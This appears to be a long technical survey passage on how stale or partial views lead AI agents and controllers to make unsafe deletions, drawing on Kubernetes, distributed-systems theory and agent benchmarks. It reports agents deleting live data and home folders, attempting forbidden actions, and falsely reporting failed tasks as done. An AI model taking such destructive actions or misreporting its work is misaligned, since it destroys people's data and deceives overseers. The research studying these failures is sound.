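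Strong reads now use far fewer computing resources. *KEP-2340*, a Kubernetes design document, describes how an API server can answer a request for the latest list from its own cache. The server looks up the current version in the central store and waits for the cache to reach it before answering. In production, the cache was fresh enough within 110 milliseconds in 99.9% of cases. Kubernetes (2025) announced in September that API servers now also keep snapshots of recent states, so they can serve all the pages of a long list from one version. An agent that takes two minutes to page through the list gets a consistent view, but that view is two minutes old by the last page.

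Controllers, the programs that keep a cluster in its intended state, mostly don't use these strong reads. A controller writes directly to the API server but reads from its own copy in memory, which it loads once and then updates from a stream of changes (a "watch"). Kubernetes' *How the controller-runtime Cache Actually Works* (2026) gives the example of a controller that raises a setting from 3 to 5, reads it back and finds 3. The copy usually catches up within milliseconds, but there is no guaranteed limit. An agent whose tools read from such a copy could mistake its own successful change for a failure and repeat it.

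According to the same article, if a stale read would cause an error, a live read does not solve the problem, because another write may be committing at that moment. If the controller tries to overwrite an object using an old version, the API server rejects the write with a conflict error. This protects the object being written, but it does not catch outdated assumptions about other objects.

### Partial histories

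Sun and colleagues (2021) describe this with a model. The central store holds a history H, the sequence of all changes, and the state S that results from it. Each component receives only a partial history H′, which contains some of the changes in their original order, and computes its own state S′ from it. H′ may lack the latest changes. It may also return to an earlier point after a restart, as in the bug that started the same unit of work on two machines.

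A component that reads only states also misses changes between reads. An agent that finds zero references to an artifact at noon and again at 12:10 can't conclude that nothing used it in between, since a worker may have registered a reference and released it.

Partial histories are hard to avoid. Copying the full history to tens of thousands of components would take too many resources, and refreshing a cache before each use slows the system down. Developers of the HBase database found that stale cached values were making some updates fail, so they forced a refresh before every such update. Right after they merged the fix, someone opened a new issue about the slowdown.

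Sieve, the testing tool from the earlier MongoDB example, grew out of this analysis. It delays updates, hides events or restarts a controller against an older copy. Sun and colleagues report that it found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, of which developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22, and that 3.5% of its alarms were false. An early version found that a controller for the Cassandra database could delete a storage volume after a stale read.

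The count shows that programmers who specialise in this environment and know about its caches still write code that depends on a complete and current view. Language models, trained largely on such people's code, are unlikely to do better without help. The count doesn't measure how often such bugs occur in practice, because Sieve creates the bad conditions on purpose.

### The 2025 and 2026 work on stale controllers

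*KEP-5647* (October 2025) proposes a partial remedy for outdated views in Kubernetes. It says that every controller works from a view that may be seconds or even minutes old, and that operators can't tell a normal delay from a dangerous one. Under the proposal, a controller records the version of its own last write. Before it next works on the same object, it checks whether its copy has reached that version. If not, it puts the task back in the queue and tries again later.

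Kubernetes (2026) turned this on by default for four heavily used controllers in April. It is the "read your writes" session guarantee and has the same limit. The controller waits only for its own changes to appear, so it could still miss the worker's new reference. Restarts also remain a problem, because a controller that restarts loses its record of what it wrote.

The August release, described by Kubernetes (2026), added a stronger measure for decisions that disrupt running work. One controller decides that a machine has failed when the machine stops renewing its lease, a periodic signal that it is running. If the controller's copy is old, a healthy machine can appear to have failed. The controller now reads the lease live before acting and, if its copy is stale, stops relying on that copy until it has caught up. This works well for a controller because it acts almost immediately after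 the read, but it helps an agent much less if the agent reasons for 30 seconds between the read and the action.

The August release also enabled by default a marker that closely resembles the artifact's reference count. A workload claims storage through a persistent volume claim, which often outlives the workload. Kubernetes now marks a claim as "Unused" when no active Pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs software) refers to it, and records when it became unused. An agent cleaning up storage might find that a claim has been unused for 40 days.

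Even the strongest available read of the marker returns only what a controller last wrote, and that controller works from a cache, so a Pod that started a moment ago may not show up yet. The marker also reflects only Pod usage. Another feature in the same release lets operators configure an autoscaler to cut an idle workload to zero Pods and restore them when work arrives. The storage of a workload that waits for a quarterly job would then show as unused for most of the quarter. Kubernetes normally holds back the deletion of a claim while a Pod is using it, but that protection doesn't apply here because there is no Pod. A fresher read of the marker wouldn't help, because the marker is accurate. The agent would have to read the workload's configuration to learn that the storage is still needed.

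## Which facts can be acted on from an old or partial view

Some observations never go out of date. If an agent reads in March that job 7 has finished, it can still rely on that in May, but a reference count can be wrong within seconds because other people and programs can change it. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly which facts can still be relied on after a delay and which can be relied on from an incomplete view.

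### Stable facts and consistent snapshots

Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, call a property of a system stable if, once true, it stays true in every later state the system can reach. Their examples include "computation has terminated" and "the system is deadlocked", where processes wait for one another and none can continue. If an agent observed a month ago that a stable property was true, it can still rely on that observation now.

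"Nothing refers to this artifact" isn't stable, because a worker who knows the artifact's name can register a reference at any time, even if no one else refers to it. By contrast, in many programming languages, an object in memory that has become unreachable stays unreachable. A program can get hold of an object only by following references from something it already holds, so once no chain of references leads to the object, the program has no way to make a new reference to it. The garbage collector (the part of the language that reclaims memory) can therefore free the object at any later time.

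An agent that pieces its view together from several reads can be wrong even about a stable fact. In one of Chandy and Lamport's examples, two processes pass a single token back and forth. An observer records the channel between them while the first process still holds the token, then records both processes after the first has sent it. The token appears nowhere in the record. Because "all tokens have disappeared" is a stable property, the observer would conclude that the token is gone for good, although it was never lost.

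An agent can miss a reference in the same way. *The Complexity of Interference* (Yatapanage, 2026) describes a garbage collector that runs at the same time as the program whose memory it cleans. The collector examines object A and finds that it refers to nothing. The program then makes A refer to C and removes B's reference to C. The collector examines B next, finds no reference there either, and frees C while A is using it. An agent that lists project A's references to an artifact and then project B's makes the same mistake if a worker moves the reference from B to A between the two reads. Both reads can be linearizable and correct even though the artifact had a reference the whole time.

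Chandy and Lamport's algorithm takes a consistent snapshot of a distributed system. One process records its own state and then sends a marker down each outgoing channel before any further message. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state and sends markers in the same way. It then records the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming channels until a marker arrives on that channel. Because channels deliver messages in order, the marker separates the messages a process sent before recording its state from those it sent afterwards, so the snapshot neither loses a message nor includes it twice.

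The snapshot may show a state that the system was never in, but Chandy and Lamport prove that this doesn't matter for stable facts. The system could have gone from its state at the start of the recording to the snapshot's state, and from there to its state at the end. A stable fact that is true in the snapshot is therefore true at the end and ever after. A stable fact that is false in the snapshot was false at the start but may have become true since. Fiedler and Traytel (2020), in *A Formal Proof of The Chandy--Lamport Distributed Snapshot Algorithm*, checked the argument by computer, including its use for stable facts.

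A consistent snapshot is much less useful for checking an unstable fact. It could show zero references even if at least one reference existed at every moment.

### What others are able to change

A deadlock is stable only as long as nobody steps in to break it, as Chandy and Lamport point out. Whether a fact is stable depends on what others may do, and the rely-guarantee method is a way to write that down. It goes back to Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, which deals with programs that run in parallel and interfere through shared storage or messages. Each program has a rely condition, which describes the changes by others that it can tolerate, and a guarantee, which describes the changes it will make. Programs can safely run together if each one's guarantee satisfies the others' rely conditions.

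A fact is stable under a rely condition if no change that the condition allows can make it false. *Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* (2021) expresses this as r(p) ⊆ p, where p is the set of states in which the fact holds and r(p) is the set of states that one allowed change can lead to from a state in p. If no single allowed change can make the fact false, no sequence of them can, so the length of time between checking the fact and using it doesn't matter.

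In an example from Hayes, Jones and Meincke (2024), a program checks that v ≤ w and then acts on the result. If other programs are only allowed to lower v and raise w, the comparison stays true even if the values the program read are out of date.

An agent can apply the same test by asking, for each premise, whether anyone has a move that would make it false. For the artifact deletion the answers look like this:

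| Premise | A move that makes it false | When the agent can carry it forward |
|---|---|---|
| nothing refers to the artifact | a worker registers a reference | the store refuses new references to it |
| nobody has deleted it already | another clean-up job deletes it | nobody else may delete it |
| policy permits the deletion | someone extends the retention period or places a legal hold | nobody can withdraw the permission |
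| the artifact sits in the environment that the task concerns | someone moves it, or changes what its name refers to | it has a permanent identifier and can't move |

In an ordinary shared store, the first three premises fail the test. The second usually fails harmlessly, because a repeated delete finds nothing to do. The failure is dangerous when people reuse names, as when the controller deleted a live MongoDB database because an earlier one had had the same name. The third is easy to overlook because policies rarely change, but a legal hold exists to stop deletions like this one.

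The fourth premise is the one that an agent can often rely on from an earlier check, provided it reads the permanent identifier and then uses that identifier in the delete command. The agents that deleted users' home folders used a variable instead. Preventing later changes also helps only if the premise was true to begin with. In Grigorev's case, the state file described production from the moment the agent unpacked it, so preventing later changes would not have helped.

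"Others" in this test means every other person or process with access, including colleagues, scheduled jobs and other copies of the same agent. Something also has to enforce the restriction, as a lock does for a limited time. A request in the team's documentation not to touch the artifact isn't enough.

Rely conditions can be hard to write. The collector that Yatapanage studies avoids freeing C because the program must mark every object it newly refers to before it changes anything else. The rise in marked objects then makes the collector search again. But a rely condition compares only the start and end of a stretch of changes, so it can't express "mark C before the next change". Yatapanage gets around this by proving that the program's behaviour protects any set of objects the collector might already have searched. Workers in a shared store can't see what an agent has read, just as the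 program can't see what the collector has searched, so a rule for them has to protect every possible reader.

### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") deals with partial views. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) introduces it with two tasks that look nearly identical. Both search a graph whose links are spread across several machines.

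In the first case, a database looks for deadlocks, which are loops of transactions waiting for one another. If two machines combine their records of which transaction is waiting for which and find a loop, the deadlock is real, whatever a third machine reports. In the second, a garbage collector looks for objects that no chain of references connects to the running program. A machine that finds no such chain among the references it has seen can't free the object yet, because the missing reference may be on another machine. It must first have heard "everything there is to hear".

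The theorem's criterion is whether a program is monotonic, meaning that extra input never removes anything from its output. In symbols, if S ⊆ T then P(S) ⊆ P(T). *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) shows with two objects that garbage collection is not monotonic. Object 0 is the root, which is always in use, and object 1 refers only to itself, so the garbage is {1}. Adding a link from 0 to 1 brings object 1 into use, which removes it from the output and leaves the empty set.

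According to the theorem, a program can be implemented consistently without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistently" means that the results don't depend on the order in which messages arrive. "Coordination" means messages that the machines must exchange no matter how the data is distributed among them. For example, even a machine that already holds every link has to query the others for more.

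Most deletions are based on inferring that something is absent, such as references, a running workload or recent log-ins. Terraform's duplicate resources came from the same kind of inference. Suppose a store's table of references takes ten pages to list. If an agent finds a reference to the artifact on page 2, it can stop reading, because nothing on the later pages would change that. But if it has found none after nine pages, it still can't conclude that the artifact is unused, because the last page might contain one.

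The theorem assumes that information only accumulates, but workers in a real store also release their references. A reference that an agent saw an hour ago may be gone by now. Relying on it does little harm, because the agent only keeps an artifact that it could have deleted. An agent can often rely on an old or partial view when it decides to leave something alone, but rarely when it decides to delete it.

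A system can sometimes add proof that a view is complete, so that a decision can rest on something present in the view instead of something absent from it. For example, an online shop's checkout message may arrive before some of the customer's changes to the shopping cart, which would then be lost. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a design in which the checkout message from the customer's browser includes a list of all earlier changes, and each server waits until it has processed the whole list. Li and Lee do something similar for garbage collection by numbering the links and adding an end token after the last one. The collector reports nothing until it has the token and every link before it, so it could wait forever. The "no more pages" marker at the end of a long list is a kind of end token, but it covers only that version of that list.

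The agent also has to know how many lists there are. Monotonic programs are exactly the ones that can run without a list of all the machines in the network. An agent that concludes "nobody uses this" after querying three systems assumes there is no fourth. This may well be the hardest part in practice, since a script on somebody's laptop can depend on an artifact without being registered anywhere.

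*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem from database queries to any system that can be described by its inputs and permitted outputs. It also specifies what the coordination must achieve. In its running example, three people vote for a or b, and the first two ballots are split. Announcing "no majority yet" is harmless. Announcing "no majority" as the final result requires closing the polls, because the third ballot would contradict it. Hellerstein calls such a step a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out outcomes that were still possible.

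A finding that an artifact has no references is final only if something refuses every later reference. An agent can't do that by reading, but the store can if it controls both the artifact and its references. Hellerstein shows that when a choice has a single owner, the owner can make it without consulting anyone.

The rule that confirming absence requires coordination has exceptions. *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) contains an early proof that only monotonic queries can be computed without coordination. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) notes that this proof applies to asynchronous systems, where messages have no deadline, and finds that the rule fails when machines work in synchronized rounds and broadcast to everyone. A likely reason is that no more messages from a round can arrive after it ends, so the lack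 of a message then provides information.

### What an agent must know before it acts

A bank designs its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it doesn't pay her. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) uses this case to introduce the knowledge of preconditions principle. If an action requires a condition to hold, it also requires the actor to know that the condition holds. The bank's rule is only about the account balance, but a machine that paid without knowing the balance could break the rule by paying a customer with no money.

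An actor's local state is all the information it can use to choose what to do. For a language-model agent, this is essentially the prompt. An actor knows a fact, in a technical sense that doesn't require a mind, if the fact holds in every possible situation in which its local state would be the same.

Suppose an agent deletes the artifact without knowing that nothing refers to it. By the definition, the agent could have received the same prompt when something did refer to the artifact. If the prompt determines what the agent does, it would delete the artifact in that situation too, destroying data that a job needs.

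It is easy to construct two different situations that give the agent exactly the same prompt. For example, after the agent reads a reference count of zero, a worker registers a reference in one situation but not in the other. The agent can't work out which situation it is in by reasoning further, because it has the same text to reason from in both. A more capable model has the same problem.

Moses's theorem covers actions that the local state fully determines, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. This randomness doesn't make the agent safe. If it deletes with probability q on this prompt, it also deletes with probability q in the unsafe situation, where the prompt is the same, so only q = 0 rules out the error.

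Reasoning can still help an agent use the information it has. Moses distinguishes between having the necessary information and detecting that one has it. A line among several hundred tool results may rule out the unsafe situation, but the agent has to find it. Reasoning can also identify a further read that would tell the safe and unsafe situations apart. If the agent doubts which environment the artifact belongs to, looking up the artifact's permanent identifier should settle the matter. No read can settle a doubt about the reference count, because a worker can always act after the last read. An agent that must never delete an artifact in use therefore can't send an unconditional delete, however carefully it has read. The decision has to be made by something that can check the references when the delete commits, such as the store itself.

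What an actor knows also depends on what is possible in the system. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message and he receives it one step later. Alice knows at that point that he has it if the network always delivers within one step, but not if messages can get lost, even though the same events took place. For the same reason, an agent can act on a count of zero references to an artifact if the store has already stopped accepting new ones, but not otherwise.

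Moses gives another example, in which four agents stand in a line, each holding a number, and the first must print the highest. Suppose the first agent has heard of 100, has a clock, and knows that each message takes one step and that no other agent is more than three steps away. If the agents pass on every larger number they learn of, the first can print 100 after three steps of hearing nothing larger. If it knew no limit on the network's size, it could have all four numbers and still not know the answer, because there might be a fifth agent.

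### Agreeing with the other party

An agent could also ask the worker whether the artifact is still needed. How much this helps depends on what the two have to agree on. Suppose the worker must switch to a new copy of a dataset at the same moment the agent deletes the old one, and neither may act alone. The agent sends "switch at noon". The message may get lost, so the agent can't act until the worker confirms. The confirmation may get lost too, so the worker can't act until the agent confirms the confirmation, and so on without end.

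The two would need common knowledge. Each must know the plan, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that, and so on indefinitely. Moses proves that actions that must happen simultaneously require common knowledge of their preconditions. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses show that, strictly speaking, practical systems can't attain common knowledge, but they define weaker forms that are often attainable. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a version for changing settings in which the traditional kind doesn't arise.

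For deletions, it is usually easier to put the two actions in order. The agent deletes the old copy only after the worker has switched to the new one and reported the switch. The agent then needs to know only that the worker has switched, which a single message can establish. If the message is lost, the old copy remains and takes up some storage. The plan works only if "the worker has switched" is a stable fact. If the worker can go back to the old copy after an error, its report may be out of date when the agent acts on it.

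### Unknown rules and small risks

All of these results assume that the system's rules are known. Determining whether a fact is stable, or what an agent knows, requires a complete account of what everyone else can do, and few organisations have one. Administrators can often bypass restrictions that apply to everyone else. Rules can also differ between two routes to the same system. For example, until the PocketOS incident, Railway's 48-hour delay covered only deletions made through the dashboard. Valid reasoning that assumed the delay applied to every deletion would have led to a wrong conclusion.

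The results also don't address how much risk is acceptable. Moses's principle forbids an action if there is any possible situation, however unlikely, in which the agent would have seen the same things and the premise would be false. The principle therefore treats a store that gains a reference to the artifact once an hour the same as one that gains a reference once a century. Hellerstein and Alvaro list a probabilistic version of CALM among their open questions. These theorems don't distinguish between losing a compiled program that takes a minute to rebuild and losing the only copy of a dataset, though an engineer might reasonably accept a 0.8% risk for the first and refuse it for the second.

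## How language-model agents use outdated observations

Moses's result limits what any agent can conclude from its prompt, however well it reasons. Language models often conclude less than this limit allows. They keep using an old observation when the prompt already contains evidence that it is out of date, sometimes just after noting the change in their own reasoning.

### A cache that nothing invalidates

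A cached copy is safe to use only if something updates or discards it when the original changes, a step engineers call invalidation. By default, nothing does this for the tool results in an agent's prompt, so the model keeps rereading old results as if they were current.

Liu and colleagues express their fresh-read test for stale observations as a formula, which applies only to observations still in the prompt. Let Cⱼ be the text the model reads at step j, and let oᵢ be what the agent got when it read resource R at step i. Then:

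stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

Their system, Concord, looks for such observations and repairs them in three steps:

- **Register.** When a tool result enters the prompt, Concord records its source, the source's version and the part that the agent read, such as lines 10 to 20 of a file.
- **Invalidate.** When the source changes, Concord finds the observations that came from it and marks those whose part changed. An edit to line 200 leaves a reading of lines 10 to 20 valid.
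- **Repair.** If the change is small, Concord rewrites the old text in the prompt. If it is large, Concord removes the old text and makes the agent read the source again.

Liu and colleagues tested Concord on 40 tasks built from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several documents. They stored the documents as files and altered a fact that the answer depended on. Once the agent had read the altered version, they restored the original without telling it. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model then answered correctly:

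| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| an alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| a tool that shows the change, required before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when nobody altered the files, so the failures came from the stale text, not the difficulty of the questions. The alerts helped mainly when they led the agent to reread the file. In GLM 5.2's runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the other 22. The tool that shows changes worked better, but with Claude Sonnet 5 it used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as Concord.

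In these constructed question-answering tasks, the change always came right after the read and always affected the answer, and no agent deleted anything. Concord detected every change only because all edits went through a tool that it monitored. It would have missed an edit that a colleague made in another program.

Concord doesn't correct conclusions the agent has already drawn, which is a more serious limit for deletions. Suppose an agent reads a reference count of zero and writes "delete the artifact next" in its plan. If Concord then changes the count in the prompt to one, the plan still includes the deletion.

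### Reasoning at the moment of action

A model can also fail to account for a change that is plainly reported in its prompt. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studies this with a small simulated file system. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces the file's name but not whether it is now locked. For example, a file that started out locked and has flipped once is now unlocked. The full history stays in the prompt, so the agent always has enough information to work out which files are locked.

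In tests of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller share of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one when written reasoning was switched on. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 22.8% without reasoning and 1.4 to 2.3% with it. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 15.2% without and 3.4 to 4.8% with.

The ranges cover different settings for how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. In eight-step episodes, the setting made little difference as long as the agent reasoned again before each command. In sixteen-step episodes, keeping all the earlier reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 4.6% to 1.7%.

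The agent's notes helped while they were correct but caused errors once they were out of date. In one test, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the researchers then announced a flip that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and in 10 of 75 with the notes removed. With both its notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file had also flipped earlier, so the model may have confused the two announcements. In a rerun, numbering the announcements and explaining that each was a separate event cut the errors from 26 to 13.

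Mouseli and Moayedi think reasoning helps partly by letting the model combine the starting value with the later flips. They asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked, without letting it reason. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, it scored 0.99 when the last stated value was still current. When flips had made that value wrong, the model tended to repeat it, and the score fell to 0.28. Reasoning raised that score to 0.77.

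Reasoning also helps the agent work out which actions the state allows. On a set of saved prompts, Qwen3-8B without reasoning aimed 49% of its attempts at locked files. Inserting an accurate table of all the locks just before the command lowered the rate only to 32%, while with the model's own reasoning it was 6%. A correct answer about the state is therefore weak evidence that the agent's next command will be one the state allows.

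When Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved files that the prompt correctly listed as locked and whose status had not changed since. In most of these errors, the model failed to apply a rule to a current fact rather than missing a change. The experiment with outdated notes is therefore much better evidence about stale observations than the 22.8% figure.

The agent also sometimes acted on incorrect reasoning. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a history in which a file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, but it never did so when using its own reasoning. The agent was told about every change in this experiment, so the results don't cover unannounced changes.

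### When only time has passed

An observation's age is often the only sign that it may be out of date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents take age into account. Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock prices to archived records. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result. People judged whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again, given different lengths of time between that result and the question.

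The researchers scored 18 models on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The best model reached about 55% without timestamps, and none passed 65% with them. With timestamps, most models called tools more often overall, including when people thought it unnecessary. Reasoning barely helped, and the Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts. A one-line reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and training on the human judgments greatly improved several small open models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

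A newer paper, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that agents usually check the time but don't always use it. It describes a user who books a medical check-up for 6 May and returns to the conversation on 5 June to ask how to spend the evening. The agent has a clock tool. Once the appointment date had passed, the four models with visible reasoning called the clock in 105 of 112 conversations, while a fifth model never called it.

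In 346 answers, the agent had the current date and the researchers could read its reasoning. In 116 of them, the reasoning stated that the appointment date had passed, but the answer still told the user to prepare for it. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Answers with this contradiction |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58 of 87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53 of 88 |
| hy3 | 5 of 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 84 |

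DeepSeek's update removed the error, while the much larger Qwen model made it in most of its answers. A longer gap didn't make the problem less common. When the prompt included a clock reading, agents treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days.

The error disappeared for every model when the prompt stated that the appointment date had passed. But about half of those answers contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing showed that the user had attended. This figure comes from a simple word search that also counts cautious phrases, so the true share of unfounded assumptions is probably lower. An agent cleaning up storage could make a similar mistake by assuming that a job had run because its scheduled date had passed.

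### Old memories and old habits

New information can make an old memory wrong without referring to it. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 such cases built from everyday conversations. It tests each case with a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a question that takes the old fact for granted, and an ordinary request whose answer depends on the new situation.

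Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% correct overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini responded correctly to 92% of direct questions about the change, 71% of ordinary requests, and only 30% of questions that assumed the old fact. When the model had to infer a consequence, as with the broken leg and the cycling, the three scores fell to 69%, 55% and 14%.

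The weakness with built-in assumptions matters for infrastructure work because many of engineers' requests contain them. For example, "Delete the unused artifacts from last month's list" assumes that the artifacts are still unused. An agent might answer correctly if asked whether they were in use, but still delete them when told to.

A model can retrieve the new information and still answer wrongly. When Chao and colleagues ran the memory system LightMem with the older model GPT-4o-mini, it found the new statement for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but 99% of the answers in those cases were wrong. The researchers' prototype, CUPMEM, selects old memories to retire when new information arrives, rather than when someone asks a question. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through gains on direct questions and questions that assumed the old fact.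 On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM still did worse than Gemini without a memory system.

An agent's own past success can mislead it in a similar way. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a tool, changed a detail of the tool without announcing it, and gave them another task of the same kind. In one run, they renamed a calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent had the new definition in its prompt but used the old name. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent reported success.

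With complete documentation, agents new to the tool succeeded in 88 to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49%. The experienced agents searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs. Of 348 failed runs, 347 ended with the agent reporting that the task was done. The six models included recent ones such as GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash.

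Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Checking the result after writing did help, but it more than doubled the number of model calls, and it comes too late to prevent a deletion. Suppose a storage tool renames its "dry_run" option, which shows what a command would delete without deleting it, to "preview". If the tool ignores unknown options, an agent that still uses "dry_run" will delete the files instead of seeing what would be deleted.

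### Correcting a record before acting on it

The agent in the opening section that stored "this artifact is unused" in March and retrieved the note in May needs a way to find and check that note before it deletes anything. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, propose one for coding agents. They write each stored record as

r = (k, v, τ, σ, π)

where k names the fact, v is its value, τ is when it was recorded, σ is the scope in which it applies and π is where it came from. For the March note, k would be the artifact's reference count, v would be zero, τ would be the date in March, σ would be the production store and π would be the agent's own query.

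StateWise steps in when the agent proposes an action with outside effects. It finds the records that the action depends on by removing or changing one record at a time, keeping everything else the same, and having the model plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record is "decision-critical", and StateWise checks whether it is still valid. It reads the system for facts that a program can observe and asks the developer about anything that depends on the developer's intentions. It saves any correction for later tasks, has the model plan again and checks the new action. If it can't confirm or correct a record that the action needs, it stops.

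In the StateWise example, an agent has a stored record that a repository branch is unprotected, but someone has since protected it. Without StateWise, the agent proposes a force push, which can overwrite other people's work. When it uses StateWise, the agent corrects its record and opens a pull request instead, so others can review the change first.

Testing one record at a time can miss an error that appears in more than one record. If two notes wrongly list the branch as unprotected, removing either one may leave the plan unchanged. StateWise also checks some closely linked records when the test is inconclusive, but the evaluation planted only one faulty record per case, so it doesn't show how well this extra check works.

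Peng and colleagues also looked for the problem in 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real conversations with coding agents. A language model flagged 60 possible cases in which an agent reused an old fact despite evidence against it and something went wrong as a result. After checking the quoted passages and their order, the researchers kept 40. This is useful evidence that the problem occurs outside laboratories. One session can contain several cases, so the result doesn't mean that 40% of sessions had the problem. The sessions also came mainly from one family of agents, and the researchers still call the 40 cases "candidates".

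The main test used 150 coding tasks with GPT-5.6-sol as the planning model. In 25 of them, the right response was to stop.

| Stored record | Correct and safe outcomes | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

One wrong record caused most of the damage. Removing it prevented many unsafe actions but also left the agent without information it needed to finish the work. StateWise did better than an agent with correct memory, so its advantage can't come only from repairing the record. It also makes extra reads, gets answers from a simulated developer and checks the final action. StateWise took no unsafe actions in 150 tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

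Telling the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh its information worked poorly. The agent did so in 105 of 150 tasks, but it got only 42.0% of the 150 right and acted unsafely in 15.3%. StateWise got 88.7% right on the same tasks. The corrections also lasted through sequences of four tasks where only the stored memory carried over. The agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0% when the wrong record stayed in place.

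StateWise would probably find the March note and query the artifact's reference count again, but the count could still change before the deletion.

### Withdrawing only the affected actions

When a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong, an agent should cancel the planned actions that require it and continue with the rest. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) gives an example with three actions. Action A requires evidence p, action B can rely on either p or separate evidence q, and action C needs neither. If p is wrong, the agent should cancel A and go ahead with B and C.

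Abouzahra tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 350 scenarios, using three versions of the instructions. The models received every premise and dependency, and each change as it arrived. They still withdrew at most 6% of the actions that had just lost their support, and fully matched the correct policy in one of 3,150 runs. Two of the models attempted a forbidden action in 78 to 95% of scenarios under the main instructions. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 31 to 50%, partly because it more often asked for verification or declined. It also completed less useful work.

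The problem is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The policy had eight possible responses with a strict order of priority, and each reply had to fit within 384 tokens, so some failures may reflect trouble with following a long set of rules. Further training raised the smallest model's share of correct withdrawals to between 63% and 86%, which supports this explanation.

The training also had side effects. A version trained on simpler examples withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had another source of support, the mistake of cancelling B along with A. Neither trained version reported any forged authorisations, although the untrained model had reported 114 of 150 in one set.

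### Small open models and frontier models

The file-lock and withdrawal experiments cover only small open models. Reasoning reduced lock violations at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so it may well help larger models too. But the measured rates, such as moving a newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases, may not apply to the most capable models.

The evidence for frontier models is narrower but still worrying. Claude Sonnet 5 got half of Concord's questions wrong without help, and GPT-5.6-sol acted unsafely in 42.7% of the tasks with a wrong record. In both experiments, the researchers placed the error where it would affect the result, so these figures show that strong models have the weakness but don't measure how often it causes harm. There is less evidence that StateWise works with other frontier models, because Peng and colleagues tested four planners, including Claude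 Fable 5, on only 20 cases. The planners got 80.0 to 94.4% correct.

Newer models aren't always better. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks with values that expire or must be copied exactly, such as login tokens and signed web addresses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 77.8%, while successive versions in the GPT-5 family scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%. The benchmark counts expired values and copying errors together, so its failure rate doesn't measure how often models use outdated observations.

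*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measures how often agents call a command that used to work but no longer does. When only the commands changed, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93 such calls per task and Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67. Claude Sonnet 5 made 5.32 when the test added other difficulties, more than twice as many as without them. Persistent memory usually reduced the number of these calls, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it raised the number from 2.38 to 2.76.

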